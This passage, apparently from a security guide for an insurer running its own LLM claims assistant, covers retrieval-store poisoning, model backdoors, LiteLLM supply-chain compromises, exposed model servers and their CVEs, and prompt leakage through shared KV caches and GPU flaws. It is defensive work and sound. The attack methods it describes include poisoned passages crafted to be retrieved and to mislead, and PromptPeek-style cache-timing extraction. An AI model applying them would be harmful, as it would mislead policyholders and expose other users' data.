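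If such a scanner flags a model, the insurer has good reason to reject it, but a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean. The insurer's main protection against a backdoor is a payment system that accepts only accounts someone has verified outside the assistant. It already needs this control to protect against prompt injection.

### False documents in the retrieval store

An attacker who cannot influence the model's training may still be able to plant passages in the document store that the application searches. *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 paper by Wei Zou and colleagues, tested this with passages made of two parts. One part resembled the question that the attacker expected, so that the search would return the passage, and the other supported a false answer. With five such passages per question in a store of millions of texts, the model gave the attacker's answer about 90%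 of the time. *CorruptRAG*, a 2025 attack, used a single passage per question.

The size of the store offers little protection because the model receives only the few passages closest to the question. The attacker must still guess the question and get text into the store. At many companies, getting text in requires a break-in or a dishonest employee, but the insurer invites strangers to upload documents, and "Is a burst pipe covered?" is an easy question to guess.

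Unlike an indirect prompt injection, a poisoned passage doesn't need to contain an instruction. It can state, for example, that policyholders have 14 days to appeal when they have 60. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would not flag that sentence.

The remedy is to control who can write to each store and which questions search it. The insurer divides its documents as follows.

| Store | Who can add text | Which questions search it | Check before indexing |
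|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wordings and claims manual | Two editors, each approving the other's changes | All questions about cover, limits and deadlines | Match with the official document |
| Internal notes | Claims handlers | Handlers' questions only | Author and date present |
| Claim files, including uploads | Policyholders, repairers and handlers | Questions about that claim only | Malware scan and a label for outside text |

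With this division, the application can take an amount or a date from the plumber's invoice, but it never looks there for rules. The plumber could still lie about the amount, but that risk existed before language models.

The insurer also needs to be able to undo a change. Every night it saves a dated version of the search index, together with the documents and the version of the embedding model, the small model that turns text into lists of numbers. It saves them together because, as Business Today points out, an index works only with the embedding model that produced it. If someone updates only the model, the application reports no error, but its answers gradually get worse.

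Suppose a false deadline enters the manual on 3 March and a handler notices it on 28 March. The insurer restores the index from 2 March and reapplies the legitimate changes made since. This corrects future answers, but to find the policyholders who already received the wrong deadline, the insurer has to search its logs for every reply that used the false page.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases

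Attackers published malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway twice in 2026. In March, according to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, they stole the project's publishing token and released two bad versions. The malware collected cloud credentials and other keys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

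LiteLLM then tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade article, lists measures including signed container images and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. Despite these measures, a malicious version, 1.107.0, came out on 21 October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company behind LiteLLM had committed to a public repository in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) explains that the company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used the key to enter an internal LiteLLM installation, whose logs contained engineers' access tokens for GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

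With three engineers' tokens, the attacker could carry out every step of the release process. The attacker used one account to change the process and start the release, a second to approve it, and a third to delete the records. The altered process took its code from a repository named Berri-AI instead of the genuine BerriAI. According to IT-Administrator, this produced signed packages containing malware. LiteLLM had also widened its release permissions that week so that two engineers could deliver daily fixes.

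Reviewing the source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub would not have revealed the malware, which was only in the files that users download. It ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. It also tried to copy the gateway's database, where companies keep their keys for outside model providers. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, Martin reports, and within four and a half hours of the release the attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials.

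Of the seven steps in the admission procedure, pinning would have helped the insurer most. The October release was online for 104 minutes and the March release for about three hours. A server that installs only approved versions would not have fetched either automatically. A waiting period would also have kept the insurer from approving them too early. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that a service sold by GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, holds new packages for three days, and that none of the service's users suffered harm.

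Waiting works because other people install the package first and discover the malware, but an attacker can get around this with malware that stays inactive for a week. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the insurer needs a faster route for those, with a second approver and a comparison between the downloaded package and its public source. In October, that comparison would have revealed three extra files.

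An internal package store also protects developers when coding assistants invent package names, as they sometimes do. In a campaign called Phantom Raven, which Lee described to Help Net Security, attackers register those names and publish malware under them. If the insurer's developers can install only from the internal store, an invented name produces an error message.

### Testing suppliers with planted secrets

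The insurer may sometimes send requests to an outside provider, for example to try a new model. It can read the provider's contract and certificates, but it can't inspect what happens to its prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a way to test this from outside. Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial security company, put canaries into about two million prompts. The team found three breached providers, stolen prompts and violations of Zero Data Retention settings, which are supposed to stop a provider from storing prompts.

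The canaries were unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of Ars Technica's reporting, the team sent each secret only once, to a single provider, so if anyone used it, the team knew which request had leaked.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the breaches. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, attackers copied every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. The stolen keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The providers were processing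 real customers' requests alongside the bait, so the attackers almost certainly have some of those requests too.

Prompts can also leak without a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts through ordinary logging. According to UA.News, links were planted in requests sent to a Chinese AI laboratory's models between July and October, and the laboratory's systems visited the links from more than half of those requests. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked to prohibit data collection or retention. Some of the requests had gone to American hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models.

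A visit to a link is weaker evidence than the use of a stolen key, because an automatic safety check might open the link while the provider is processing the request, without storing anything. Such a check cannot explain the links that Cybernews says someone opened months after a single request, or the one that turned up in a company's internal chat in China. The test can also miss leaks, because a thief who copies a prompt and never touches the canary leaves no trace. The number of breached providers is therefore at least three.

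OpenRouter forwards customers' requests to many model hosts. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced the removal of three providers in response to Dragos's findings. OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. It found no breach of its own systems.

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises the explanations that three hosts have published. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential that let an outsider download stored prompts. Phala reported a compromised server. Novita misconfigured its routing and sent some requests to the model's developer for more than five months. A customer would have learned little about these faults by asking the three hosts about data retention.

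Intermediaries also add risk because they handle prompts and credentials in plaintext. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes an experiment in which 17 free routing services used AWS canary keys that had passed through them.

Moore advises companies to run models on their own infrastructure where possible, and otherwise to deal directly with a major provider. The insurer already runs its models in-house, which keeps its prompts away from these hosts but makes it responsible for handling everything the hosts got wrong. It should remove passwords, keys and account numbers from prompts before sending them to any outside service. It can also use Dragos's method on a small scale by sending each supplier a few invented insurance claims every month, each with a unique canary link and a key to an empty account.

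### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models was a security risk and that removing the models later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Companies choose these models because they perform well and are cheap and easy to customise.

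The warning covers several risks that the insurer should consider separately. Dragos's findings about the Chinese laboratory concern prompts that customers sent to hosted models. If the insurer downloads the weights as a safetensors file and runs them on a server without internet access, its prompts do not reach the developer. The file cannot open a connection by itself, and prompts could leave only through the tools that the insurer gives the model, such as one that sends email.

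Hidden behaviour in the weights is harder to rule out. A developer controls all the training data, so it could plant a backdoor without having to add 250 documents covertly. A company can inspect the file to confirm that it contains no code and matches the developer's release, but no available test can show that the model has no backdoor. The chairmen's concern is therefore reasonable on this point.

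The same limit applies to American and European models, whose developers also train on the public web, where an attacker from any country can publish poisoned documents. Excluding Chinese models removes the risk that a Chinese developer, perhaps under pressure from its government, deliberately built in a backdoor. How much this matters depends on how one judges the developer's motives, and the model's weights provide no evidence of those. A defence contractor has good reason to take the risk seriously. An insurer that handles burst-pipe claims is more likely to be targeted by a fraudster, who could attack the application through an uploaded invoice, than by a foreign state.

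The proposed restrictions would not bind a European insurer without American federal contracts, but the insurer could still lose access to updates or face similar rules at home. Once a year, it can check whether removal would take years by running its stored test cases on another developer's model and recording how long its engineers need to make the claims assistant work with that model.

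## Closing exposed services and patching the serving software

Software that passed every check before installation can still accept requests from unauthorized users. In many recorded attacks on LLM systems, the server was reachable from the internet and either required no login or did not check what logged-in users were allowed to do, so the attackers did not have to trick the model.

### What scans and honeypots found

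In 2026, Intruder, which sells vulnerability scanning, searched for exposed AI services and described the results in an article it contributed to The Hacker News. It took just over 2 million hosts from certificate transparency logs, the public records of the certificates that servers use for encrypted connections. It sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models locally, and 31% responded without requiring a login. Intruder also found over 90 exposed installations of tools for building chatbots and agents, some in government and finance. Any visitor could have changed the workflows in these installations.

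The 31% is a share of the Ollama servers that Intruder could reach, not of all companies that run models. Some of those servers probably belonged to hobbyists, since one reply began "Greetings, Master".

Researchers set up honeypots, fake servers that record every visitor, to learn who looks for open servers. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 80,469 (88%) came from two internet addresses in eleven days. The senders probed more than 73 model endpoints with harmless questions, such as how many states there are in the United States. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise told IT Brew that the answers help distinguish one model from another. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reports the same question in honeypot logs at SANS, a security training organisation. He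 concludes that the senders want to find open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

Some attackers want to sell access to the exposed servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes 35,000 sessions on honeypots run by Pillar Security, an average of 972 a day. Scanners first listed the open servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, machines linked to a marketplace called silver.inc tested whether the models worked. The marketplace then resold access to models at discounts of 40 to 60%, while the servers' owners paid for the computing. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

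Buyers of such access also take a risk. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, reposted from SANS's diary, describes a honeypot that someone had added to a pool of "free" models. A stranger's coding assistant connected to the honeypot and sent it the session history and the output of file commands. The insurer's developers should avoid free or heavily discounted model access, even for experiments.

The session counts are a poor guide to the number of attackers. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses lies in the range that Cohen and Fogel attribute to silver.inc, so the two companies partly recorded the same operation. Security researchers also add to the totals. GreyNoise thinks they were probably behind another campaign in its data, and Intruder's own "Hello" would look like an attack in a honeypot's log. The honeypots do show that strangers find an open model server within hours. Intruder, GreyNoise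 and Pillar all sell protection against this problem, but Stevens, a volunteer at SANS, saw the same thing.

The PoeLLM campaign is stronger evidence because its victims were real servers. According to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026), Black Lotus Labs traced the campaign back to April 2026. From May, the attacker scanned mainly for port 3000, the default for the PDF converter Gotenberg, and port 4000, the default for LiteLLM. Infected servers mined cryptocurrency and searched for new victims. They got their control server's address from four words in a poem on GitHub, which the attacker edited whenever the address changed. Ankura (2026) puts the peak at about 800 active servers a day.

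Black Lotus Labs belongs to Lumen, which sells security services. Its count covers only servers that this attacker could break into. Hundreds of those servers ran Gotenberg or the code-hosting program Gitea, neither of which is LLM software. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that LiteLLM had released a fix in April for the flaw the attacker probably used.

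Attacks on open ports are constant and automated, and the insurer can stop most of them with measures it already knows from its other servers. The honeypot evidence doesn't prove that open ports cost companies more than prompt injection does, because a honeypot has no payment tool or real claim files to attract the fraudster with the invoice.

### Five flaws and their remedies

Each of the following flaws has a CVE number, its entry in the public register of known software vulnerabilities.

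**Before version 0.17.1, Ollama could leak data from memory when it compressed a model (CVE-2026-7482).** It relied on the data size stated in the model file, so a file that overstated its size made the program read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory. According to The Hacker News, that memory could hold access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The leaked data ended up in the new model file, which the attacker could have the server upload elsewhere. The remedy is to update Ollama and, because it has no login of its own, to put one in front of it.

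**LiteLLM ran commands for any user (CVE-2026-42271).** The LiteLLM gateway can connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. To let users test a connection before saving it, the gateway started the tool with a command the user supplied. Before version 1.83.7, it checked neither the command nor the user's role, so anyone with an account could run programs on the gateway. Attackers combined this with a flaw in a web component that let them in without an account. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by Wiz, describes attackers using the test function to install a cryptocurrency miner on Wiz's honeypots, with a fake reply that made the test appear successful.

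**LiteLLM let ordinary users change its settings (CVE-2026-35029).** The function for changing the gateway's configuration did not check whether the user was an administrator. Müller's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* shows that an ordinary user could make the gateway send its secrets and files to an outside server. An update that adds the missing checks fixes both LiteLLM flaws.

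**Langflow executed code that it was supposed to check (CVE-2025-3248).** Developers use Langflow to assemble LLM applications from visual blocks. A function meant to check whether code is valid ran it on the server without confining it. Although the CVE number dates from 2025, *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) described active attacks in July 2026 that turned servers into bots to flood other sites with traffic. A company that uses Langflow should update it and keep it on a separate network.

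**Attackers could crash Nvidia's monitoring tool (CVE-2026-47483).** Nvidia's DCGM Exporter publishes GPU readings such as memory use and power consumption. Anyone who could connect to it could make it consume resources until it crashed. Operators would then lose those readings, and models on the same machine might slow down. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found the exporter open to the internet on more than 2,000 GPU servers belonging to about 300 organisations. The insurer should install Nvidia's fix and let only its monitoring server connect to the exporter.

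### Why the gateway needs the most protection

With a gateway, a company doesn't have to copy its keys into every application, but the keys are all stored in one place. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker who takes over a LiteLLM server can read all the prompts and replies it forwards, along with the provider keys and the secrets for decrypting other saved credentials. The insurer runs its own model and has few provider keys, so it would be harmed more by the exposure of its prompts, which contain policyholders' claims.

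Attackers know where to find a gateway's keys. On Wiz's honeypots, they read the gateway's master key, which gives full control, from the running program's memory because no file contained it. Soon after LiteLLM disclosed a different flaw, CVE-2026-42208, the security company Sysdig saw attackers go straight to the database tables that hold keys. Penligent notes that Sysdig did not confirm any use of stolen keys.

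Operators often can't tell at first how an attacker got in. *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes a customer of the security company Darktrace whose LiteLLM gateway began mining cryptocurrency on 12 June. Its port for SSH, the usual remote login for servers, was open to the internet, and outsiders had tried many times to connect. The gateway then downloaded 3.42 megabytes from an address that hosted mining software, and minutes later it contacted a mining pool. Arribas Lopez considers SSH a plausible way in but had no server logs to confirm it. Wiz recorded the same download address in attacks through CVE-2026-42271, so the gateway software is at least as plausible a way in. Without those logs, the customer would have to both close the SSH port to the internet and patch the gateway.

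LiteLLM's makers had a similar problem in October. Help Net Security reported that they first suspected the attacker had entered their internal gateway through a recently patched flaw, but investigators later traced the entry to the unrevoked master key. The key was especially useful to the attacker because the gateway was open to the internet. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Contained* that some of the company's early statements were inaccurate or incomplete. A company in this position should replace all the keys the gateway held, whichever explanation seems most likely at first.

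### Closing the insurer's services

1. List every endpoint, meaning every address at which a program accepts requests. At the insurer these include the engine, the gateway, the search database, the GPU monitor and any prototype that a developer left running. Intruder found services whose owners clearly believed they were internal, so the insurer should scan its own addresses from outside and search the certificate logs for its own domain names. If the list is incomplete, questions about American states may turn up in the logs of a server that nobody recognises, or an unknown machine may appear on the cloud bill.

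2. Put a login in front of every endpoint, and replace default keys. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that Wiz tested 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways in February 2026. Of these, 294 accepted the default master key, including 191 that required no login at all. A missing login shows in the logs as successful requests without a user's name. Many different keys from one address mean that someone is guessing. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* describes an address that sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models while trying 40 keys.

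3. Segment the network, so that each server can contact only the machines it needs. Handlers' computers reach the application, the application reaches the gateway, and the gateway reaches the engine. Prototypes get a separate segment without customer data. If segmentation fails, connection logs may show a GPU server trying to log in to other machines, as some of PoeLLM's victims did.

4. Restrict outbound traffic. The engine needs no internet access, and the gateway needs only the addresses of approved suppliers. Miners have to be downloaded and stolen data have to leave, so this limits the damage after a break-in. Cashdollar recommends blocking unusual ports, but the miner in Darktrace's case used the ordinary port for encrypted web traffic, and PoeLLM read its poem on GitHub, which many companies allow. A list of permitted destinations is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ports.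 Repeated blocked connections to an unknown address are a warning. If nothing blocks them, the insurer may notice slower answers or a higher electricity bill, but an alarm for high processor load is not enough. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a miner that limited itself to 50% of the processor.

5. Give keys short lives. A key that lasts an hour would have expired before October's LiteLLM attacker began testing stolen keys, about four and a half hours after the theft. A key that lasts 24 hours, stolen at a random moment, would still have worked in (24 − 4.5)/24 ≈ 81% of cases. Short lives don't help while the attacker is still on the server and can read each new key. The signs of theft are attempts with expired keys, use from an unfamiliar country, and charges for models that the insurer never uses. Spending caps limit those charges.

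6. Test that restricted roles are really restricted. After every update, a script logs in with a claims handler's rights, calls each administrative function and expects a refusal. It then repeats the calls with a nonsense key. Corgea's *CVE-2026-59822 LiteLLM MCP Streamable HTTP Auth Bypass* explains why the second test matters. Before version 1.84.0, LiteLLM's tool connections could treat a failed login as an anonymous visitor and let the request continue. The sign of failure is an administrative change in the logs under the name of someone who isn't an administrator, or under no name.

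7. Set a deadline for every security update. A missed deadline shows when a running server reports an older version than the one the insurer last approved. The inventory alone can mislead, because a server may keep running the old program until someone restarts it.

### A patch timeline for the gateway

CVE-2026-35029 shows how little warning a company may get. According to Müller, the security firm SEC Consult reported the flaw to LiteLLM's makers on 26 February 2026, and they confirmed receipt on 10 March. They released a fix on 1 April and disclosed the flaw on GitHub on 3 April, without coordinating the date with SEC Consult. SEC Consult published its detailed advisory on 21 April.

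Wiz warns that attackers often build an exploit as soon as a fix appears in the public code, which here was two days before the disclosure. And 3 April was Good Friday, when an insurer's offices are closed. Suppose the insurer was running version 1.81.12, the one SEC Consult had tested, on two gateway servers.

| Time | Action | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 3 April, noon | An automatic alert matches the disclosure with the inventory and calls the engineer on duty | The ticket names both servers and their version |
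| Friday, 4 p.m. | The login proxy blocks the configuration function for everyone except two administrators | A handler's test account receives a refusal |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | The engineer searches the logs for earlier configuration changes | Every change has an administrator's name, or the insurer opens an incident |
| Saturday | A colleague compares the new package with its public source and loads it on the isolated machine | A second person approves it |
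| Sunday | The engineer tries the forbidden change on test copies of the old and new versions | The old version accepts it and the new one refuses |
| Monday | The insurer updates one server, watches it for four hours, then updates the other | Both running programs report the new version |
| Tuesday 7 April | The engineer repeats the role tests on both live servers | Both refuse, and the ticket closes |

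Tuesday's tests must go directly to the gateways, because the proxy's temporary block would refuse the requests even if the server were unpatched. Sunday's test on the old version is also necessary, because a test that has never detected the flaw can't show that the flaw is gone.

The test also settles a disagreement about which version contains the fix. Müller lists it in a nightly (preliminary) build of 1.83.0, and *Security Update*, by LiteLLM's founders (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), confirms 1.83.0. Infosecurity Magazine, reporting research by the security company Check Point, gives 1.83.9, but that figure also covers a second flaw, which may explain the difference.

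For any flaw that lets an outsider or an ordinary user run code or reach secrets, the insurer can make this pace its rule by blocking the flaw within four hours and installing a verified fix within four days. It shouldn't wait for proof that criminals are using the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploited vulnerabilities, but it didn't add CVE-2026-42271 until June, after PoeLLM had begun scanning for LiteLLM servers in May.

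Deadlines that start with a disclosure still don't cover fixes released before the flaw is announced. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws that let a default low-privilege user become an administrator and run code on the server. LiteLLM released the complete fix in version 1.83.14 on 2 May, but the public disclosure came on 15 June. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* notes that gateways updated only as far as 1.83.7, the version that fixed CVE-2026-42271, were still open to this chain. The insurer should therefore also update every month to the newest release that has passed its waiting period, even if no flaw has been announced. With a three-day wait, it would have had this fix by 5 June at the latest, ten days before the disclosure.

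## Keeping users apart on shared engines and GPUs

Even when an engine is patched and requires a login, it handles all its authorised users' requests in the same memory. The insurer's claims handlers and policyholders share one engine, so a fault in it can let one person's request affect another person's answer.

### What users share

Requests in a batch share the GPU's steps and the program loop that decides what runs next. They may also share cached data. Many prompts begin with the same tokens, such as the insurer's standing instructions, so an engine can keep the KV cache of a finished request and reuse it for any later prompt that starts the same way. This is called prefix caching or prompt caching, and it avoids repeating the prefill for the matching part.

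Departments can share a model through adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, often made with a method called LoRA, that adjusts a base model for one task. The engine loads the base model once and can process requests from the claims and legal departments in the same batch, applying each department's adapter to its own requests. Only the engine's bookkeeping separates one user's data from another's.

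### How GRIEF finds faults between users

Tests that send one request at a time miss faults that appear only when requests overlap. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer developed mainly at the University of Maryland to find these faults. A fuzzer is a program that generates many varied inputs and checks for failures. Each of GRIEF's inputs is a trace, a timed list of events that specifies when each client sends a request, what the request contains, and when the client cancels or disconnects. Every request is valid, so the engine should accept it.

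GRIEF runs each trace against a live server and records delays, outcomes and cache use. It keeps the traces that cause unusual behaviour and varies them by shifting times, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces. For example, it can fill the cache with one trace just before another puts the server under heavy load.

An unexpected reply may still be noise, because a change in load can alter the rounding and therefore the reply, as Thinking Machines showed. GRIEF replays the suspicious trace under controlled conditions, without random token choice, and finds the first token at which the two replies differ. It then computes

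Δ = L(y′) − L(y)

where y is the original token, y′ the replayed one, and L the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token during the replay. If y was among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, the two tokens were nearly tied, and GRIEF dismisses the difference. Otherwise it treats the difference as a fault.

Suppose the insurer's assistant proposed €2,300 at first and €2,800 in the replay. If the replay gave the digit 8 a probability of 48% and the digit 3 47%, Δ is about 0.02 and rounding can explain the change. If the probabilities were 99% and 0.01%, Δ is about 9.2, and the engine probably worked from different data the first time.

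### Three kinds of failure in vLLM and SGLang

The team ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine, with a model of only half a billion parameters.

| Failure | Found | In vLLM | In SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted cache or broken isolation | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One user's requests slow down everyone else's | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures add up to 13, but the paper's text gives 15 potential vulnerabilities, and Brachfeld (2026), writing for the university in July, gives 16. The paper lists two CVE numbers, with more requested, and Brachfeld lists four. Both give ten confirmed vulnerabilities, so that is the safest number to use.

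Zhao and colleagues tested how a corrupted cache affects answers by giving an 8-billion-parameter model school arithmetic problems. They ran each problem alone, beside a normal request, and beside a request that triggered the fault, ten times each. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, 48 at a party and 15 from her mother. The model gave the correct answer, 87, every time it ran alone, and 63 every time it ran beside the trigger. The wrong answer was fluent and well formatted, but it left out the friend's 24 outfits. In other cases, the model repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space, or gave an answer first and then tried to justify it.

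At the insurer, the same fault could drop one item from a repair bill. The handler would probably blame hallucination, the model's tendency to make things up, so nobody would check the engine.

The published experiment shows altered answers, not stolen text, although Brachfeld also writes that one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. When the researchers replaced the triggering prompt with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same, which would be unlikely if the trigger's text were leaking into them. The university's higher count may include later findings. The insurer's threat register lists only cached data reaching another user, so it needs another row for corrupted answers.

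The slowdown experiment used eight ordinary clients, whose median time to first token was 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then began sending the same valid request repeatedly, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, the eight clients together received only 16 first tokens, with a median delay of 18.8 seconds. The server stayed up and reported no error. When the ninth client stopped, the median fell to 12.2 milliseconds.

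The eight clients were delayed because the repeated request created so much CPU work that the operating system kept suspending the loop that drives the engine, leaving the GPU idle in the meantime. They were not just waiting behind a long job. Fair scheduling inside the engine cannot help while the scheduler is suspended, and a cap on simultaneous requests would not have helped either. A token budget can limit attacks that deliberately fill the KV cache, but this attack works differently.

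The harmful request used a combination of documented settings. The claims assistant needs only a few of the engine's settings, so the gateway can block the rest. Policyholders who type into the website cannot choose these settings, but an analyst with a script or a thief with a stolen key could.

GRIEF found the crash in SGLang after about two minutes. Its 53-event trace mixed requests for the base model and two adapters while the cache was under pressure. The engine's list of active adapters then stopped matching the adapters it had loaded. Replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The logs showed successful replies until just before the crash, so an operator without the trace would have had trouble finding the cause. The insurer can avoid this fault by not serving several adapters from one engine.

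These failures occurred with a small model on a fast GPU, so general overload did not cause them. The tests do not show how often the failures would occur with a large model spread over eight GPUs under a normal day's traffic. To investigate this, the insurer can run several hundred old claims questions on a test server before each engine update, first alone and then under mixed load. It can then check any differences using GRIEF's method. In production, it can send a question with a known answer every minute. A long delay would reveal a slowdown even if the server reported no error.

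### What response times reveal

Prefix caching can leak information even when it works correctly. The first token of a reply arrives sooner when the beginning of the prompt is already in the cache, so a short wait may reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used one account to send a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another to send a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared the delays with those for completely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind and a statistical test with a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared at least one cache between unrelated customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings,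 so the results may not describe those services today.

Gu and colleagues distinguish caches that serve one user, one organisation or everyone. They consider the risk within an organisation slight, because its owner decides who belongs to it. That reasoning applies only partly to the insurer's handlers, who may not all have access to the same claims. It does not apply to policyholders, because a single cache on the insurer's engine would be shared among thousands of strangers.

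The auditors already knew the text they were looking for. An attacker who doesn't know it has to guess, but can do so piece by piece. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on defences, describes an attack called PromptPeek, in which the attacker tries different continuations and looks for signs of a cache hit. A six-digit claim number has a million possible values, but if each digit were a separate token and the attacker could detect every match, finding it would take at most 60 guesses. Engines that match only larger blocks of tokens make this harder, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once.

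According to *CachePrune* (2026), such an attacker needs only an ordinary user's access and the model's public tokenizer. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three published attacks reconstructed prompts with a 100% success rate. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cautions that the timing may be harder to exploit in practice. At the insurer, the document search adds its own delays, and policyholders cannot control the passages the application places before their question. An analyst who can call the engine directly faces neither obstacle.

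### What separate caches cost

An engine finds reusable entries by a key it computes from the tokens. *Governing the KV Cache* attributes the leak to this key, which does not depend on who sent the text. The remedy is to add a salt, a secret value for each user, to the computation. The same text from two users then produces different keys, so neither user's guesses can match the other's entries.

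The cost is that the engine has to compute and store the same text again for each user. Suppose the insurer's model has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and stores 8 pairs of key and value vectors per layer for each token, with 128 numbers in each vector and 2 bytes per number. One token then takes up

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

of cache. Standing instructions of 3,000 tokens need almost 1 gigabyte. One shared copy is cheap, but separate copies for 200 handlers would fill 197 gigabytes. The engine could delete copies to make room, but it would then have to recompute the instructions when the handler returned, and the first token would arrive later.

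Some designs share everything except text that a classifier marks as sensitive. *Mirage* points out that every marked passage still has to be recomputed in full. The classifier also has to recognise that a street name or a type of damage could identify a claim. *Governing the KV Cache* describes a simpler option, boundary salting, which it says preserves reuse between users. The natural boundary at the insurer is the end of the standing instructions, which are the same for every handler and should contain no secrets. Everything after them gets the user's own salt.

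### Escape from GPU containers

Companies often run an engine in a container, a package that holds a program and its files and isolates them from other programs on the machine. All the containers on a machine share its operating system kernel. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPUs by running helper programs on the host with high privileges.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266 (severity 9.0 out of 10), a flaw in one of these helpers. The helper accepted settings from the container it was preparing, and a malicious container could use those settings to make the helper load the attacker's code. This gave the attacker full control of the host, including other customers' data and models on it. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and NVIDIA's GPU Operator up to 25.3.1. NVIDIA published its bulletin in July 2025, and toolkit version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw.

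The attacker only needs to get someone to run the container, even if the server can't be reached from the internet. The insurer should therefore put container images through its admission procedure, particularly those analysts download for experiments. Wiz had reported a similar escape from the same toolkit a year earlier and advises companies not to rely on containers alone. Giving each group of users its own virtual machine adds a stronger barrier, because each machine has its own kernel.

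### Bit flips in GPU memory

Software on a shared GPU can also damage data that it has no permission to write. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, flipping bits there.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first successful attack of this type on a separate graphics card. It flipped up to eight bits across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000. The paper reports that one flip was enough to reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do this much damage because some bits in a weight encode its order of magnitude. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest of these bits turns 0.5 into 32,768.

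Error-correcting code (ECC) was the recommended remedy. On these cards, it appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, which lets the GPU correct one flipped bit and detect two. ECC takes 6.25% of the memory and can slow a model by up to 10%. In 2026, the Toronto team's GPUBreach attack showed that bit flips could lead to control of the whole computer, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, but ECC still stopped that attack.

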